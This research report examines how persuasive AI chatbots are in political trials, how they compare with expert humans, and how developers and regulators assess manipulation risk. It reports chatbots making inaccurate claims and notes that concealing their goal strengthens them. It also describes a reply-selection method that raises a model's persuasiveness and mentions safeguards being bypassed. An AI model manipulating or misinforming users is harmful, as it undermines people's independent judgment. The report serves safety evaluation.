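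Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. In a trial published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in three countries to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that, before the 2024 US election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large.

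When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its effect in Poland fell by 78%. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may also make a chatbot worse in other ways, so the fall may overstate the importance of facts. Some of what the chatbots presented as fact was inaccurate, and in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

According to Nature Asia's press release on the trial, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Revealing a chatbot's goal halved its effect in the UK disclosure experiment, so a campaign that hid its goal might have a larger effect than these figures suggest, if it could get voters to talk to the chatbot.

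The US effects were roughly four times those of political advertisements measured in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is weak because the advertising figures come from different surveys of different people. Chen and colleagues compared the two directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a campaign video or an unrelated video. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the campaign video by 13.5.

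A survey fault stopped the minimum-wage video from playing, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. The video's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This second comparison is valid only if the reweighting accounted for every important difference between the samples. Both comparisons also favour the chatbots in one respect, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

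**Expert humans.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments in which humans or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table gives the results for political opinions, in points on a 0–100 scale.

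| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | the best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | at least a semifinal in a major international competition, and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
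| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters (interval 3.1 to 6.1) is based on the AI's average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points. The second figure is safer because it compares people whom the researchers randomly assigned at the same time. It also makes coaching look more useful, since the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

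The researchers also estimated each persuader's individual effect, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* therefore shows that AI is better at persuading strangers in typed conversation, where speed matters a great deal. Canvassers who talk to people on their doorsteps are not slowed down by typing.

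In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p, a difference of 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity on the street for seven years.

The December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues seems to contradict these results. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found a difference between language models and humans of only 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But its search ended in May 2025, and it covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections.

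The 12 results also varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues could account for most of this variation by combining language model, format and topic, but they warn that a statistical model with so many factors may overfit 12 data points. The average therefore covers a mixture of older systems and formats, and a value near zero means only that those systems, in those formats, matched human persuaders on average.

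### Why one score per model is not enough

Chen and colleagues describe their ranking of models as stable, with Claude first and Grok last. That is true of the averages, but they tested each model with two instructions, one simply to persuade and one to rely on information. These are the effects in their second experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to rely on information |
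|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the drop for OpenAI's models is probably real. GPT-4.1's effect also dropped in the first experiment, from 17.1 points with the plain instruction to 12.7 with the information instruction, and the standard errors there were only about 1 point. But in the *Levers* trial, the information instruction was the best of eight on average and beat the plain one by about 2 points.

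Training after a model's initial development also affects how persuasive it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size. The earlier one moved opinion by 8.6 points and the later one by 11.8. According to the trend across all the models, a tenfold increase in a model's computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Giving models personal information about the participant added 0.4.

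A determined user could also make a model more persuasive than the version the evaluator tested. *Levers* trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the one predicted to change the person's opinion most was sent. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with that of the earlier GPT-4o. The same method added less than 1 point to the effect of leading commercial models.

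A trial that uses only one instruction gives a lower bound on how persuasive a model can be, because another instruction might work better. An evaluator can try several instructions in a small first trial, retest the most effective one with new participants, and report only the second estimate. The same procedure is used to check an effect found in a promising subgroup.

### How developers and regulators use the results

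In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The manipulation level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

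Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and concludes that the model reached neither that level nor the alert thresholds. The company acknowledges process harm but explains that the framework focuses on outcome harm. A model that often tried to manipulate people but seldom succeeded would therefore pass.

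The report also states that Google's assessments now aim more directly at the additional harm expected in the real world. For manipulation, that requires combining the effect of a conversation about an imaginary investment with reach and engagement figures like those advertisers collect, and an estimate of how much harm each successful manipulation would do.

Such frameworks often use "uplift" for the help a model gives someone who wants to do harm. Google cites a biology trial that compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The equivalent for manipulation is the model's effect minus the effect of whatever persuaders the malicious user could otherwise employ. In the expert-human experiments, this difference was about 8 points for ordinary people and about 5 for elite debaters, compared with about 13 for a neutral chat. Even the 8-point difference may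 understate the help, because a scammer who uses AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

Two parts of Google's framework could let a model's persuasiveness rise unnoticed. First, Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and it judges this largely from general features such as size and benchmark scores. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that persuasiveness can change a good deal even when size does not. Google may run lighter versions of its specialised tests at this stage, and these should include a short persuasion trial.

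Second, when a model has reached a critical level, Google can consider what other public models already do. If every developer does the same, each release may add little risk while the total keeps growing, just as small differences between consecutive models can add up.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025. It then removed the category and chose to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic did not set a threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood. Under those versions of the two policies, no effect in a persuasion trial, however large, would have triggered a predefined response.

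European rules fill some of this gap. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and lists human uplift studies as one possible method. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Like the Act, the code defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues note, so a benchmark that measures attempts at manipulation addresses only part of what the code covers.

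### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Speed | Causal validity | Realism | Subgroup information | Can it isolate manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of attempts | very low | hours | none for effects on people | low | only how the model treats different kinds of user | detects attempts but not their effects |
| Simulated persuadees | low | hours or days | weak | low, and hard to check | unreliable | can vary technique freely, but the effects are simulated |
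| Model judge on real transcripts | low | days | none on its own | as high as that of the conversations | shows who encounters manipulation | detects techniques but not their effects |
| Paid randomized trial | moderate to high | weeks or months | strong | moderate | good for large groups that join such trials | yes, with a matched honest group |
| Holdout in a live service | high, and needs the company's help | months | strong | high | best for large groups of actual users | rarely, because deliberate manipulation of users is unethical |

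Paid trials are cheaper than commonly thought. The expert-human experiments paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. At that rate a 25-minute session costs £5, so the 1,140 people needed to detect a rise in the signature rate from 12% to 18% would cost about £5,700, plus the survey company's fees. Detecting a rise from 12% to 14% would cost about £45,000. Human persuaders are the expensive part, since the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

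Before release, a developer can run benchmarks on every candidate version and use simulated people to find broken prompts and obvious failures. Neither method can show that a model is safe, so the final candidate also needs a paid trial. The trial needs separate honest and manipulative groups, and a neutral chat that stays the same from one release to the next. Only the developer can easily run such a trial before release. Chen and colleagues began their first experiment in August 2025 and had to run another in November because a new generation of models had appeared. The expert-human experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

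After release, the main unknown is exposure, meaning how often the chatbot argues for something unprompted and with which kinds of user. A developer can have a model judge count these cases, then use a holdout to measure the effect. Companies often test a new version by giving it to a random part of their users, so they already have a treated group and a control group. If they asked a random sample of each group the same few questions about current issues, they could detect a difference in influence under ordinary use. Before comparing the answers, they should check that the two groups responded at similar rates.

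Live tests are suited to measuring unintended influence and the effects of ordinary product features, such as memory or advertising. Criminals or governments that deliberately misuse a model may use it outside the company's own service, so a paid trial combined with an estimate of how many people they could reach is a better way to assess that misuse.

### What access an outside evaluator needs

Anyone can run a paid trial on a public chatbot. King reports that Google DeepMind has released all the materials for its human studies, so an outside group could test rival models with the same tasks and information cards. This would give different companies' models a common control condition, which current safety reports lack.

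To test a model before release, the evaluator needs early access to a fixed version and control over its standing instructions. A version without refusals is also important, because if the model declines to manipulate participants, the trial measures its safeguards, which may fail if someone finds a way around them. The evaluator should test the protected version too, because the difference between the results shows how much the safeguards achieve. Under the EU code, developers should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, as part of monitoring after release.

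The company also has to permit the work, because its usage rules may forbid political persuasion. Their agreement should let the evaluator publish every group's rate, whatever the result.

To run a test in a live service, the evaluator needs a record of who was in each group, a log of exposures that covers the control group, and the outcomes. The evaluator can't reconstruct missing records later, as the Facebook studies found with auction data, and so should help design the log before the test begins. The evaluator usually doesn't need the raw conversations if the company runs the evaluator's code and someone independent can check that the company used the full data.

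Transcripts need the tightest control. The paper on the expert-human experiments came with the data and code needed to reproduce its results but only 24 example conversations. The rest were withheld because they often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. *Levers* did this for research, using 56,283 conversations to train the model that chose the most persuasive replies. Outside evaluators who need to read such transcripts should do so on a secure system that the data cannot leave.
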